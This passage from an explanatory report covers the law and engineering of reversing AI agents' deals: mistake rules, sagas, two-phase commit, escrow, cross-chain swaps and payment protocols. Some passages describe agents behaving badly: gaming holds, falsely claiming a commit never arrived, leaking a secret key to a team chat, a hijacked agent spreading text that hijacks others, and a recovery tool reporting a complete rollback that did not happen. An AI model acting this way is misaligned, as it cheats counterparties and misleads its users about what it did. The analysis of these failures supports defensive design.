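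This protection covers only human slips. The buyer who ended up with a second snowboard in Anthropic's market made no slip himself, because his agent chose the board, so he would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

Another part of section 10 can still apply between two agents if the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching transmission errors. Suppose both agents must read back the quantity in every order. A fault turns the bakery's order for 1 pallet into 100, and the carrier's agent skips the read-back that would have exposed it. Because the bakery followed the procedure, it can avoid the mistaken order.

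UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for an agent's unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on such an action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the bakery's agent has booked one pallet every week and suddenly books 100, the carrier should probably suspect a fault. The snowboard sale would stand, since nothing suggested to the seller that the buyer already owned the same board.

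This test is hard to apply when an agent also represents the other party, because someone has to decide what that party "knew". UNCITRAL considered a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions but left the matter to judges. They had already faced it in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency trades.

Businesses don't have to wait for legislation. A working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offers clauses that two companies or a marketplace could adopt. They wrote it for the European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules and has not yet approved this set. The draft has four options for an agent's unexpected action:

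| Option | What the agent's user must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The action doesn't bind the user |
| B | Object promptly | Both parties review the action and may agree to set it aside |
| C | Promptly reject or accept the action | The user chooses whether it takes effect |
| D | Reject the action promptly | The action binds the user if no prompt notice arrives |

Option D looks like the best default. Under it, the carrier can treat silence as consent, whereas option A could let the bakery object after the truck has left. Option C openly lets the user keep lucky mistakes and reject unlucky ones. Option B gives no real right to withdraw, since the other side must agree. None of the four compensates a party that spent money on the deal before the notice arrived, so the contract should specify who bears that cost.

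Much also depends on what counts as unexpected. The draft lets the parties measure an action against the contract, what they could reasonably expect, or the user's own settings. Using the user's settings is risky for the other side. The bakery could disown a $300 booking by pointing to a $260 limit that the carrier never saw. Another clause, which makes each party guarantee that its agent's settings match the contract, would help here.

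For consumers, the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further than UNCITRAL's law. The institute adopted them in 2025 as a model for legislation. They cover the design of assistants, the contract for supplying them, the deals that algorithms make, and the supplier's liability to third parties.

EU consumers already have a simpler remedy for many online purchases from businesses. They can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to show that their agent malfunctioned. This right wouldn't help the bakery, which is a business, or someone who bought a snowboard from a colleague. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) examines whether EU consumer law as a whole is ready for agents, which could make some consumers less vulnerable and others more vulnerable.

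### Stopping a program that carries out the deal

Cancelling a contract achieves little if a program keeps carrying it out. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act addresses this for smart contracts, which are programs that execute agreed terms automatically. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these programs must have a way to be safely terminated or interrupted, along with access controls and an archive of transactions and code. The article applies only to agreements to share data, so it wouldn't cover a program holding the carrier's deposit.

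Even this limited duty may disappear. Bird & Bird reads the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in 2025, as eliminating Article 36. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes a milder change, which would drop the current obligation but link compliance to common technical standards. The change had not become law by July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, the member states' compromise text was still open to negotiation at that time.

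Whatever the EU decides, the parties to a deal can require a stop mechanism themselves, but they then have to settle who may use it. If the carrier alone could halt the program that holds its deposit, it could do so at 11:59 on Friday and fail to deliver without losing any money. If only the bakery could, it might freeze the deposit after the flour had arrived. Requiring both agents to consent prevents these abuses, but it also lets either one block a stop when the program has gone wrong. A neutral marketplace is better placed to hold the power, under terms that fix how long a stop lasts and who gets the money if the parties can't agree.

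## Undoing actions already taken

Stopping a program prevents further steps but doesn't undo the ones it has already taken. Suppose a traveller's planning agent arranges a trip to Berlin through three other agents. A flight agent sells the seat for $400, a hotel agent sells the room for $300, and a payment agent tries to charge the traveller's card $700. If the bank declines the card after the flight and hotel agents have confirmed, both bookings remain in place and someone owes money for them.

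Databases avoid half-finished states with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, extend the idea to AI agents. They note that transactions fit agents less easily, because an agent decides its steps as it goes and often relies on outside services that can't take part in a transaction.

### Three ways to book a trip

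The simplest technique is to delay actions that have outside effects. The planning agent prepares the card charge and the itinerary email but sends neither until every part of the trip is ready. If the hotel is full, the agent deletes both drafts before anyone outside has seen them. This works well for emails and charges but badly for the seat, because another passenger can buy it while the agent waits. The agent also can't get a booking reference until it sends the booking request.

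Two-phase commit solves this by having the other agents do the holding. One agent, here the planning agent, acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks each agent whether it can go ahead. The flight agent sets a seat aside, the hotel agent sets a room aside, and the payment agent reserves $700 on the card. Each one saves a record that will survive a crash and votes yes. An agent that can't go ahead votes no.
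2. If every vote is yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells the agents to complete their parts. If any agent votes no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator tells them all to release what they are holding.

An agent that votes yes gives up its right to withdraw. If the coordinator disappears before announcing its decision, the flight agent can't safely release the seat, because the coordinator may already have decided to commit. It can't complete the sale either, because another agent may have voted no. It can ask the hotel and payment agents, and if either has heard the decision or voted no, the flight agent knows what to do with the seat. But if all three voted yes and none has heard the decision, they have to keep the seat, the room and the money locked until the coordinator returns. This is called blocking, and the plane might leave with the seat empty. Letting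 the flight agent release the seat after an hour would end its wait, but could leave the traveller with a hotel room and no flight.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, cite blocking and the cost of coordination as reasons to prefer a third technique, the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. In a saga, each agent completes its step immediately, and each step has a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. With some illustrative cancellation fees, the trip looks like this:

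| Step | Action | Compensating action | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Cancel the flight | A $50 fee |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Cancel the hotel | A $30 fee |
| 3 | Charge the card | Refund the card | The days until the refund arrives |
| 4 | Email the itinerary | Email a correction | Whatever readers did after the first email |

If step 3 fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, at a total cost of $80. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, for example, cancelling the flight first might make the hotel charge the full rate.

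A saga doesn't leave anyone waiting for a coordinator's decision, but outsiders can see its unfinished state. For example, another guest may have found the hotel full and gone elsewhere during the few minutes when the room was taken. It makes sense to leave the hardest steps to reverse until last, like the email in the table.

### Keeping a record of what to undo

Language models tend to lose track of earlier steps in a long task, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to reverse them. In Chang and Geng's SagaLLM, a model drafts an itinerary with the traveller. The system turns the approved plan into a series of bookings, each paired with a step that cancels it. It keeps a record outside the model of what each step did and which later steps depend on it. Separate agents, each given only a small amount of text, check for broken constraints. When a booking fails, the system uses the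 recorded dependencies to decide what to cancel and replans only the affected part of the trip.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models on four scheduling problems. In one problem, friends are running errands around Boston before a 3 p.m. wedding photo when an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had one of them leave for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though OpenAI's o1 also found a workable but cautious schedule. They judged each case individually and gave no overall score. All four problems were about schedules, so the tests measured an agent's memory of past events more than its ability to cancel bookings.

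*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the recovery to the model. Its software logs every call an agent makes to an outside tool. After a failure, it retries the call if the problem looks temporary, and then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it undoes all the logged calls in reverse order. It then gives the model an accurate summary of what happened so that the model can continue. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, and a language model fills in any pairs they leave out.

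On existing customer-service tests, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of tasks, but handing a task to a human could also count as a success. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed only 2% itself, compared with 99% for RAC. Perera and colleagues then wrote three harder problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

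| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM, modified | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight problem most resembles the Berlin trip, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. They suspect hallucination, but three runs are too few to tell. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because they had to repair its published code to make it work. In one extra test without the usual limits, the repaired version replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real bookings, each compensation might have cost a cancellation fee.

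When RAC can't find a way to undo a tool's action, it makes the dangerous assumption that the action had no effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless actions, such as printing text, have no opposite, and an error message for each would disrupt normal use. But if the payment agent offers no refund tool, RAC could report a complete rollback while the traveller is still missing $700. It would be safer to alert a person whenever there is no known way to undo an action that moves money.

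### Holding back what nobody can undo

No compensating action can unsend a message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent work on a shadow copy of its files and holds its emails, payments and other outgoing requests in an outbox. The system also records which results fed into which later actions. Before anything becomes final, it checks the whole chain, then releases or discards all of it. This can catch harm that no single step reveals, such as when an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary in a team chat.

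Chen and colleagues tested their system, Cordon, on 45 workflows they had built, each of which led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as checks on individual tool calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but because the same team designed the system and the tests, this result is closer to a demonstration than an estimate of how Cordon would do elsewhere.

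They also ran 15 trials in which an agent made a scripted mistake and the system had to restore its files. Cordon's rollback took a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task every time. The standard restore command in Git, a widely used tool for tracking file versions, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could never resume. But Cordon can restore only the files it controls. The important changes in the Berlin trip are in the airline's and hotel's records, and a booking request still in the outbox doesn't hold a room.

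Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) combine staged effects with the saga in *Atomix*, and illustrate the method with a trip much like this one. The agent makes reservations immediately, because it needs real confirmations and can cancel the reservations later. Atomix holds the confirmation email and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the trip falls through, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. It also waits for earlier tasks involving the same booking to finish before finalising anything. In a test where four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders, about five conflicting changes per run went through without protection, and none did with Atomix.

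To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call in a set of customer-service tasks a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives managed between 0% and 7%. One alternative, which restores the agent's last saved state and continues from there, did about as well at 53%. The two differed far more in a test with 500 emails that the agent should have called off:

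| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The last row is worrying because actions are hard to classify reliably, as Waghmare and Sufi's attempt showed.

Software on the agent's side can't prevent every failure. If the trip ends with two irreversible steps, a non-refundable ticket and a bank transfer, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and if the second fails, the first can't be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the services can prevent this, by supporting two-phase commit or something similar, which ordinary web services and email systems don't. Atomix is also open to a mild form of blocking, since an agent that hangs can delay the others until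 the system gives up on it.

### When nobody knows whether a request worked

These techniques need to know which steps succeeded. Suppose the payment agent sends the $700 charge to the bank and the connection fails before it gets a reply. Retrying and undoing can now both do harm:

| What happened to the charge | If the agent sends it again | If the agent cancels the trip |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | The traveller pays once | The traveller pays only the cancellation fees |
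| It went through, but the reply got lost | The traveller pays twice | The traveller has paid for a trip that no longer exists |
| It is still on its way | The traveller pays twice | The traveller will soon pay for a trip that no longer exists |

A common precaution is to give each request a unique key, so the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With a valid key, sending the charge again is safe in all three cases. But the bank has to support these keys, and they usually expire.

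*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that starts with a list of everything that might have happened and removes whatever new evidence rules out. The controller can query the service, wait, retry, compensate, continue with other steps or hand the case to a person. It rejects any action that would cause a new violation in even one of the remaining possibilities, however unlikely, and declares the task complete only if the goal holds in all of them.

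In the trip, the controller might first ask the bank whether the charge went through. If the answer is no, the charge could still be on its way, so the controller can't safely retry yet. But if the bank guarantees that every charge takes effect within ten minutes or not at all, the controller can wait ten minutes, ask again, and safely retry if the answer is still no. If the bank offers neither a guarantee nor a working key, a person may have to take over.

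Zhu and colleagues first compared ways of choosing among the permitted actions in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28 of them, but so did simple rules such as checking and waiting before acting again. The planner incurred 188 units in simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of rules, but it needed 9.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.14.

Zhu and colleagues then tested two small open-weight language models, with the same safety check blocking harmful actions. The models completed 9 of 58 cases when they saw only the evidence, and 30 when they also saw the planner's recommended next step. Advice from the simple rules might have helped just as much, since the rules had matched the planner, but the researchers didn't test this. A business could reasonably start with the rules, which are cheaper to run.

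Zhu and colleagues also gave the controller a full list of the ways each service might behave, which a real bank wouldn't supply. If the list omits a possibility, a harmful action can look safe.

### Undoing what an agent remembers

After a trip is cancelled, the planning agent may still have a note that the traveller will be in Berlin in June, and a month later use it to book a restaurant there. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. Only 27 provide any way to roll back decisions that relied on stored information, while 269 deal with retrieving it. None reports how often recovery succeeds, or what resources it takes, after stored information becomes corrupted.

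Ding and colleagues call these figures scoping estimates, and their collection is incomplete. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so they would probably have found more if it were common. Cordon's trials provide the kind of recovery measurement the survey found lacking, but only for files, not for what an agent has learned.

### When the agents have different owners

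An operator that controls every agent can order each one to reverse its step. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks can help with a malfunctioning agent even if few other people adopt them. In the tests above, a cancellation could fail for technical reasons, but no agent refused one to keep the money.

An airline's agent might well refuse to cancel the flight as the saga plans. If someone else has to perform a compensating action, the planning agent needs to get their promise to do so before it books. For example, it could require the flight agent to accept cancellations for 24 hours at a fee of $50, and turn to another airline if it won't.

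Two-phase commit is also easy to abuse when the agents have competing interests. After all three agents have voted yes, the planning agent can delay its decision and watch the price of flights. If the fare falls to $340, it aborts and books again, saving $60. If the fare rises, it commits at $400. The airline can't sell the seat in the meantime, so it has given the traveller a free option. A rival airline could request holds on dozens of seats and never decide.

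The flight agent can cheat too. If a late buyer offers $600 for the seat, the agent can sell it and claim that the decision to commit never arrived. The other parties can't easily tell this lie from a lost message. A neutral coordinator that keeps its own record of votes and decisions would make such claims easier to check, and a holding fee that rises with time would discourage delay. For some digital assets, the parties can replace the coordinator with a swap that returns everyone's property if the exchange isn't completed by a deadline.

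Self-interest also makes evidence less reliable. Zhu and colleagues' controller assumes that each service answers questions according to known rules. But a hotel that wants to keep $300 may falsely claim that the cancellation arrived too late. The planning agent should therefore send cancellations through a marketplace that issues timestamped receipts, or get a signed acknowledgement from the hotel.

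Chan and colleagues propose "rollback infrastructure" for agents, which would include the means to void or undo an action and a way to request this. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and exchanges cancel some mistaken trades. Similar systems for agents would have to handle more kinds of action and possibly many more requests. They could also protect people outside a deal. If a hijacked agent sent out text that hijacked other agents, the operator of the messaging system could withdraw the text before it spread further. Some harm could not be undone, such as an injury caused by a robot, and for these cases Chan and colleagues suggest prevention or compensation instead.

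Chan and colleagues expect businesses to resist having to reverse transactions. Merchants would find it harder to predict demand if the share of orders that agents undo varied widely, and someone would have to review the requests to undo them. Where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, they think governments could step in, much as US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

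Easy reversal also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others bear the consequences of their mistakes. If travellers can undo any booking for free, they have less reason to supervise their agents, and developers have less reason to build in safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as a form of insurance, with a premium or a deductible. The deductible should be high enough that travellers check their agents' bookings, but not so high that they put off reporting a hijacked agent.

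## Default outcomes: escrow, timeouts and preset terms

Cancelling a booking through an airline's agent requires the airline's cooperation. Two agents can depend less on each other's cooperation if they agree at the start what happens when one of them goes silent, fails or disputes the result. Most such fallback terms combine escrow with a timeout. In escrow, a third party or a program holds money or goods until set conditions are met. A timeout is a deadline after which a preset outcome takes effect.

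### Four tests of a fallback term

A good fallback term runs without the other side's help and uses resources that will exist when needed. Someone can verify its trigger, and neither side gains by causing it. Clauses that sound sensible often fail one of these tests:

| Test | A clause that fails it | A better clause |
|---|---|---|
| It runs without the other side's help | The carrier refunds the $300 if it doesn't deliver | A program that holds the $300 refunds it at noon on Friday |
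| Its resources will exist when needed | The carrier sends another truck | The carrier pays to keep a second truck on standby until noon on Friday |
| Someone can verify its trigger | The bakery gets a refund if the carrier doesn't try hard enough | The bakery gets a refund if the dock scanner hasn't logged the pallet by noon |
| Neither side gains by causing it | The bakery keeps the whole deposit if the flour is late | The bakery keeps only enough of the deposit to cover its loss |

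A forfeited deposit can give the bakery a reason to make the delivery fail. Suppose the carrier posts a $200 deposit, and a replacement truck on Friday costs $450. If the carrier fails to deliver, the bakery gets back its $300 payment, collects the $200 and pays $450 for the other truck. It has then spent $250 on delivery instead of $300, so it has a reason to keep the carrier out by leaving the dock gate locked. The contract can prevent this by paying the bakery only its $150 loss and sending the other $50 to an insurance pool. The carrier still loses $200, which is enough to deter it from taking the stranger's load.

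An agent can also cause a timeout by blocking a message. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that agents might disrupt a network to keep a mediator from seeing other agents' commitments. It also points out that even a tamper-proof program depends on accurate inputs. A bakery that controls the dock scanner could unplug it at 11:50, so the carrier should insist on a second source of evidence, such as a location record from the truck.

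### An escrowed purchase, step by step

With these repairs, the flour deal could run as follows:

1. By 6 p.m. on Wednesday, the bakery's agent pays $300 into escrow and the carrier's agent pays in $200. If only one of them pays, the program returns the money and there is no deal.
2. By noon on Friday, the program must receive a delivery record from the dock scanner or the truck.
3. If a record arrives, the bakery's agent has until 4 p.m. to object. Objecting costs $30, which the bakery gets back if it wins.
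4. If the bakery objects, the marketplace where the agents met has until noon on Monday to rule.

The program then divides the $500 in escrow like this:

| What happens | Bakery | Carrier | Insurance pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery record arrives by noon on Friday | $450 | $0 | $50 |
| A record arrives and the bakery doesn't object | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| The bakery objects and the marketplace rules in time | Whatever the ruling awards | The rest | $0 |
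| The bakery objects and the marketplace misses its deadline | $0, plus its $30 fee | $500 | $0 |

The program handles silence differently at each step. If the carrier's side sends nothing by noon, the program treats the delivery as failed, because the carrier is better placed to show that it delivered. If the bakery sends nothing by 4 p.m., the program treats the flour as accepted, because otherwise the bakery could keep it and delay payment by not answering.

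The default for a missed ruling is harder to choose. If the program refunded the bakery, the bakery could object to every delivery and hope that a backlog kept the marketplace from ruling in time. Splitting the $300 price would create a weaker version of the same incentive. Paying the carrier would match the delivery record, but a bakery that received the wrong flour would lose $300. No default passes all four tests here, because scanning a delivery doesn't show whether it contains bread flour or cake flour.

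### Swapping two assets without a middleman

A single program can hold everything in the flour deal, but not when two agents trade tokens on separate blockchains. Blockchains are shared ledgers that no single party controls, and a program on one can't detect what happens on another. The usual solution is a hash time-locked swap, which *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) presents as a version of two-phase commit for parties that don't trust each other.

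The swap relies on a hash function, which turns a secret into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. Agent A picks a secret and publishes its code. Once A reveals the secret, a program can check that it matches the code.

Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, allow enough time at each step for one agent to act and the other to notice, and suggest about 12 hours. The swap then has these deadlines:

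| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | A locks its tokens in a program that pays B if it receives the secret by hour 36, and otherwise refunds A |
| Hour 12 | B locks its tokens in a program that pays A if it receives the same secret by hour 24, and otherwise refunds B |
| Hour 24 | A submits the secret and collects B's tokens, which makes the secret public |
| Hour 36 | B submits the secret and collects A's tokens |

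A has to lock its tokens first because it knows the secret. If B went first, A could collect B's tokens without locking anything.

The deadlines have to be staggered because B can't collect until A has revealed the secret. If both programs issued refunds at hour 24, A could submit the secret one minute earlier and take B's tokens. B would then have a minute to notice the secret and use it, and if B was too slow, A would get its own tokens back as well. Setting the deadline for A's tokens 12 hours later gives B time to collect them.

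Under this arrangement, B loses the tokens on both blockchains if it "falls asleep" and misses the final deadline, as Engel and colleagues note. Two-phase commit tolerates such lapses better, because a database that crashes can get the decision from the others when it recovers. An agent that runs only when someone sends it a message shouldn't take B's side of a swap unless it can schedule its own checks.

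### The free option to walk away

The deadlines prevent theft, but either agent can still back out. After A locks its tokens, B can watch prices for up to 12 hours. If A's tokens lose value, B can abandon the swap without losing anything, while A's tokens stay locked until hour 36. If B locks its own tokens, A can then watch prices until hour 24 before deciding whether to reveal the secret. Xue and Herlihy call it a "sore loser" attack when one agent abandons the swap partway through and leaves the other's assets locked up.

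In finance, the right to complete a trade or let it lapse is called an option, and buyers pay for it. Here, each agent gets an option for free, so in a volatile market both have a reason to move as slowly as the deadlines allow.

Suppose both sets of tokens are worth $1,000 at the start. A's tokens keep that value, while B's are equally likely to be worth $900 or $1,100 when A has to decide:

| Value of B's tokens | What A does | A's gain | B's gain |
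|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | Completes the swap | $100 | −$100 |
| $900 | Lets it lapse | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | | **$50** | **−$50** |

The gains are measured against each agent keeping its own tokens, so a swap that looked even is worth $50 to A at B's expense. B may also want to sell its tokens while their price is falling, but can't because they are locked.

Xue and Herlihy's remedy is for both agents to post a premium before they lock their tokens. An agent that walks away forfeits its premium to the other. But the program that holds A's tokens also holds B's premium, and it can't tell who caused a failure. It can see that nobody collected A's tokens, which could mean that B never locked its own or that A never revealed the secret. So it pays B's premium to A in both cases, and A has to post a larger premium to make up for this. If each agent should receive $20 when the other walks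 away, B posts $20 and A posts $40:

| What happens after A locks its tokens | A's $40 | B's $20 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete the swap | Returns to A | Returns to B | Nobody pays |
| B never locks its tokens | Returns to A | Goes to A | B pays A $20 |
| B locks its tokens, but A never reveals the secret | Goes to B | Goes to A | A pays B $20 |

A $20 premium doesn't remove the option. When B's tokens fall to $900, A would still rather pay $20 than lose $100 by completing the swap, so its average gain only falls from $50 to $40. A would complete the swap if the fall were less than $20. Engel and colleagues say that a 2% premium is often appropriate in practice, but tokens whose price can move 10% in a day need a much larger one. Xue and Herlihy suggest estimating the premium with a standard formula for pricing options. Their main aim is to compensate honest agents for having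 their assets locked up. A could instead pay B a nonrefundable $50 at the start, as the buyer of an ordinary option does, which would make the swap in this example fair on average.

Posting premiums creates a smaller version of the same problem, because one agent has to post first and the other can then walk away. Xue and Herlihy propose starting with a tiny premium that protects a larger one, which in turn protects the tokens. With premiums of 1%, three rounds are enough to protect a $1,000,000 swap while exposing only $4 at the start. They concede that no design can eliminate the risk. The extra steps also give prices longer to move, since even a single round pushes the last deadline from hour 36 to hour 72.

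Larger groups need larger premiums, because if one agent's failure stops a second agent from paying a third, the second has to recover the premium it forfeits. In a swap where every agent trades with every other, the deposit required from an agent that starts the process can grow exponentially with the size of the group. Extra rounds of small premiums keep this deposit manageable. An earlier proposal, which Xue and Herlihy credit to Robinson, breaks a large swap into many tiny ones so that little is at stake at any moment, but it works only for assets that the parties can divide freely.

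### Expiry, refunds and disputes in payment protocols

Two protocols show how far payment systems for agents now provide such terms. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets merchants and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, is basing its own payment specifications partly on AP2. x402 adds payments to ordinary web requests. It launched in May 2025 and processed more than 100 million payments within a few months.

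Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs "open mandates" that set limits, such as which items the agent may buy and how much it may spend. When the agent finds an offer, it signs "closed mandates" for that purchase, and the merchant checks them against the limits. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour, but the expiry field is optional for closed mandates. A user can also set a total budget or a range of payment dates.

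Expiry is a good fallback for the user because the agent loses its authority even if nobody acts. AP2 handles a silent merchant less well. To prevent double spending, an agent that has presented a mandate may not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. Merchants have to send these receipts, but if a merchant doesn't, an agent that follows the rule can't take the order elsewhere. If the merchant replies that it can't confirm that the purchase fits the limits, the agent can ask the user to approve it directly, which works only if the user is available.

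AP2 records refund terms but does not enforce them. *A2A Extension for AP2* gives an example for an earlier version, in which the payment mandate included a refund period of 30. The version 0.2 payment mandate has no such field. Instead, the sample purchase for version 0.2 includes "30-day returns" in the details that the merchant signs. The buyer could therefore prove that the merchant made the promise, but would still have to get the merchant to honour it.

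AP2 also leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others, though its mandates and receipts together show what the user authorised and what each party saw. In the flour deal, these records could prove that the bakery ordered one pallet for $300, but not that the pallet arrived.

The time limits in x402 are much shorter. A sample request in x402's *Payment Schemes* gives the buyer 60 seconds to pay. The basic payment type has no built-in refunds, which matters little when an agent buys a weather report for a fraction of a cent. A newer specification, *Scheme: authCapture*, adds refunds for larger purchases. The buyer authorises a maximum amount, and an intermediary called a facilitator either puts the money in escrow or sends it straight to the seller. With escrow, a designated authoriser can pay the seller or cancel the payment, and the buyer can reclaim the money if the authoriser does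 neither by the deadline. The authoriser can be the facilitator or a program, so the bakery and the carrier could write their delivery rules into a program.

This kind of escrow passes the tests of running without the seller's help and having the money available, but it holds only the buyer's money. A seller that lets the deadline pass loses only the sale, so a buyer with an urgent order should ask the seller for a deposit too. Support is also uneven. For example, the three payment types listed in Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*, part of a toolkit for sellers, don't include the refundable one.

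Fortytwo's *x402Escrow* is a separate program with a similar purpose. The buyer signs for a maximum amount, and the facilitator locks that money. The facilitator later releases the payment, and the program refunds the remainder. If the facilitator goes offline, the money goes back to the buyer after a timeout. The buyer still has to trust the facilitator to release the right amount.

Developers have proposed rules for what happens after a payment, though these are individual drafts that no standards body has adopted. AlgoVoi's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) defines a standard record for full, partial and rejected refunds, but not how to decide them. *ADRP* (2026) would add a dispute procedure to AP2. An agent could flag a problem, but the flag would expire unless the person or company behind the agent confirmed it. They would then file the dispute and pay a fee, and an arbitrator would release,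 refund or split the money in escrow. This division seems sensible because the agent may notice a problem first, but its owner bears the cost of a groundless claim.

Card companies are working on the related problem of enforcing a budget across several purchases when each merchant sees only its own sale. EMVCo, which manages the EMV card payment standards, released a draft framework for public comment until 30 September 2026. It would create a shared record of what the consumer authorised, which the companies involved could consult and update before, during and after a purchase.

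### An arbiter with fixed rules

Escrow and timeouts apply once the agents have a deal. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration, built by the technology company Cognizant, in which fixed rules also decide whether there is a deal. The buyer's side submits a request with a private spending limit, and conventional code on the seller's side submits a sealed bid with the lowest price the seller will accept. A program called the arbiter then returns either a binding offer or the message "NO_AGREEMENT".

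The rule is simple. Let S be the seller's lowest price, and let U be the buyer's limit or the list price, whichever is lower. If S is no higher than U, the price is

(U + S) / 2,

rounded down to the nearest cent. This is the Nash bargaining solution for two sides that have equal bargaining power and care only about price. In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a list price of $1,050, the seller would accept $910 and the buyer would pay up to $1,000, so the price is $955. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no agreement.

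The language models can still look for sellers, ask about prices and choose when to open a negotiation. They can't set the binding price, offer concessions, change the request or see the other side's limit. They can't spend money either, because the buyer has to approve an offer before the system holds any funds. Cognizant restricts the models this way because it considers them often too kind and trusting to bargain well. A fixed formula would also prevent gaps like the one between the two bicycle sales in Anthropic's office market, if the owner set the same limits each time.

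In the flour deal, the arbiter would set the price at $300, halfway between the carrier's minimum of $240 and the bakery's maximum of $360. But Cognizant acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee that both sides will report their limits honestly. If the bakery claimed it would pay no more than $300, the price would fall to $270. If the carrier also exaggerated and asked for at least $340, there would be no deal, and the two would miss out on the same $120 as when both made firm demands.

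The price can also reveal the private limits. If the list price was at least $360, the bakery can double the $300 price, subtract its own $360 limit and learn that the carrier would have accepted $240. It can use that figure the next time they negotiate.

The formula considers only price, which is a serious limitation for reversible agreements. It ignores delivery times and cancellation terms, so a firm $300 promise looks the same as a $300 promise that the carrier can drop on Friday morning. The bakery would have to set the deadline, the deposit and any right to withdraw in its request before bidding starts. If its needs then changed, it would have to make a new deal.

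Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. Sun and colleagues give the example of an auctioneer who looks at everyone's bids and adds a fake one to raise the price. Similarly, an operator that favoured the carrier could reveal the bakery's limit, and the carrier could then raise the price to $355 by claiming a minimum of $350. Cognizant expects this service to come from independent companies that both sides trust, and warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck. A request should therefore have its own expiry time, so the bakery can call another carrier if the arbiter is down on Wednesday evening.

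## Default terms under market stress

A default term that works in a single deal can fail when many deals need it at once. For example, if an arbiter breaks down, one bakery can easily call another carrier, but there may not be enough trucks if every bakery in the city does the same.

Financial markets have already tested default terms under stress, because traders have long left much of their work to software. The programs in the cases below followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents. They couldn't detect an absurd price unless a programmer had written a check for it.

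### Placeholder prices that became real

In April 2017, a trading program in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The program traded on Quoine's exchange for B2C2, a market maker, which is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped without enough usable orders, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, gave it a backup price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen thought a trade at the backup price was unlikely.

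It took a chain of failures to make one happen:

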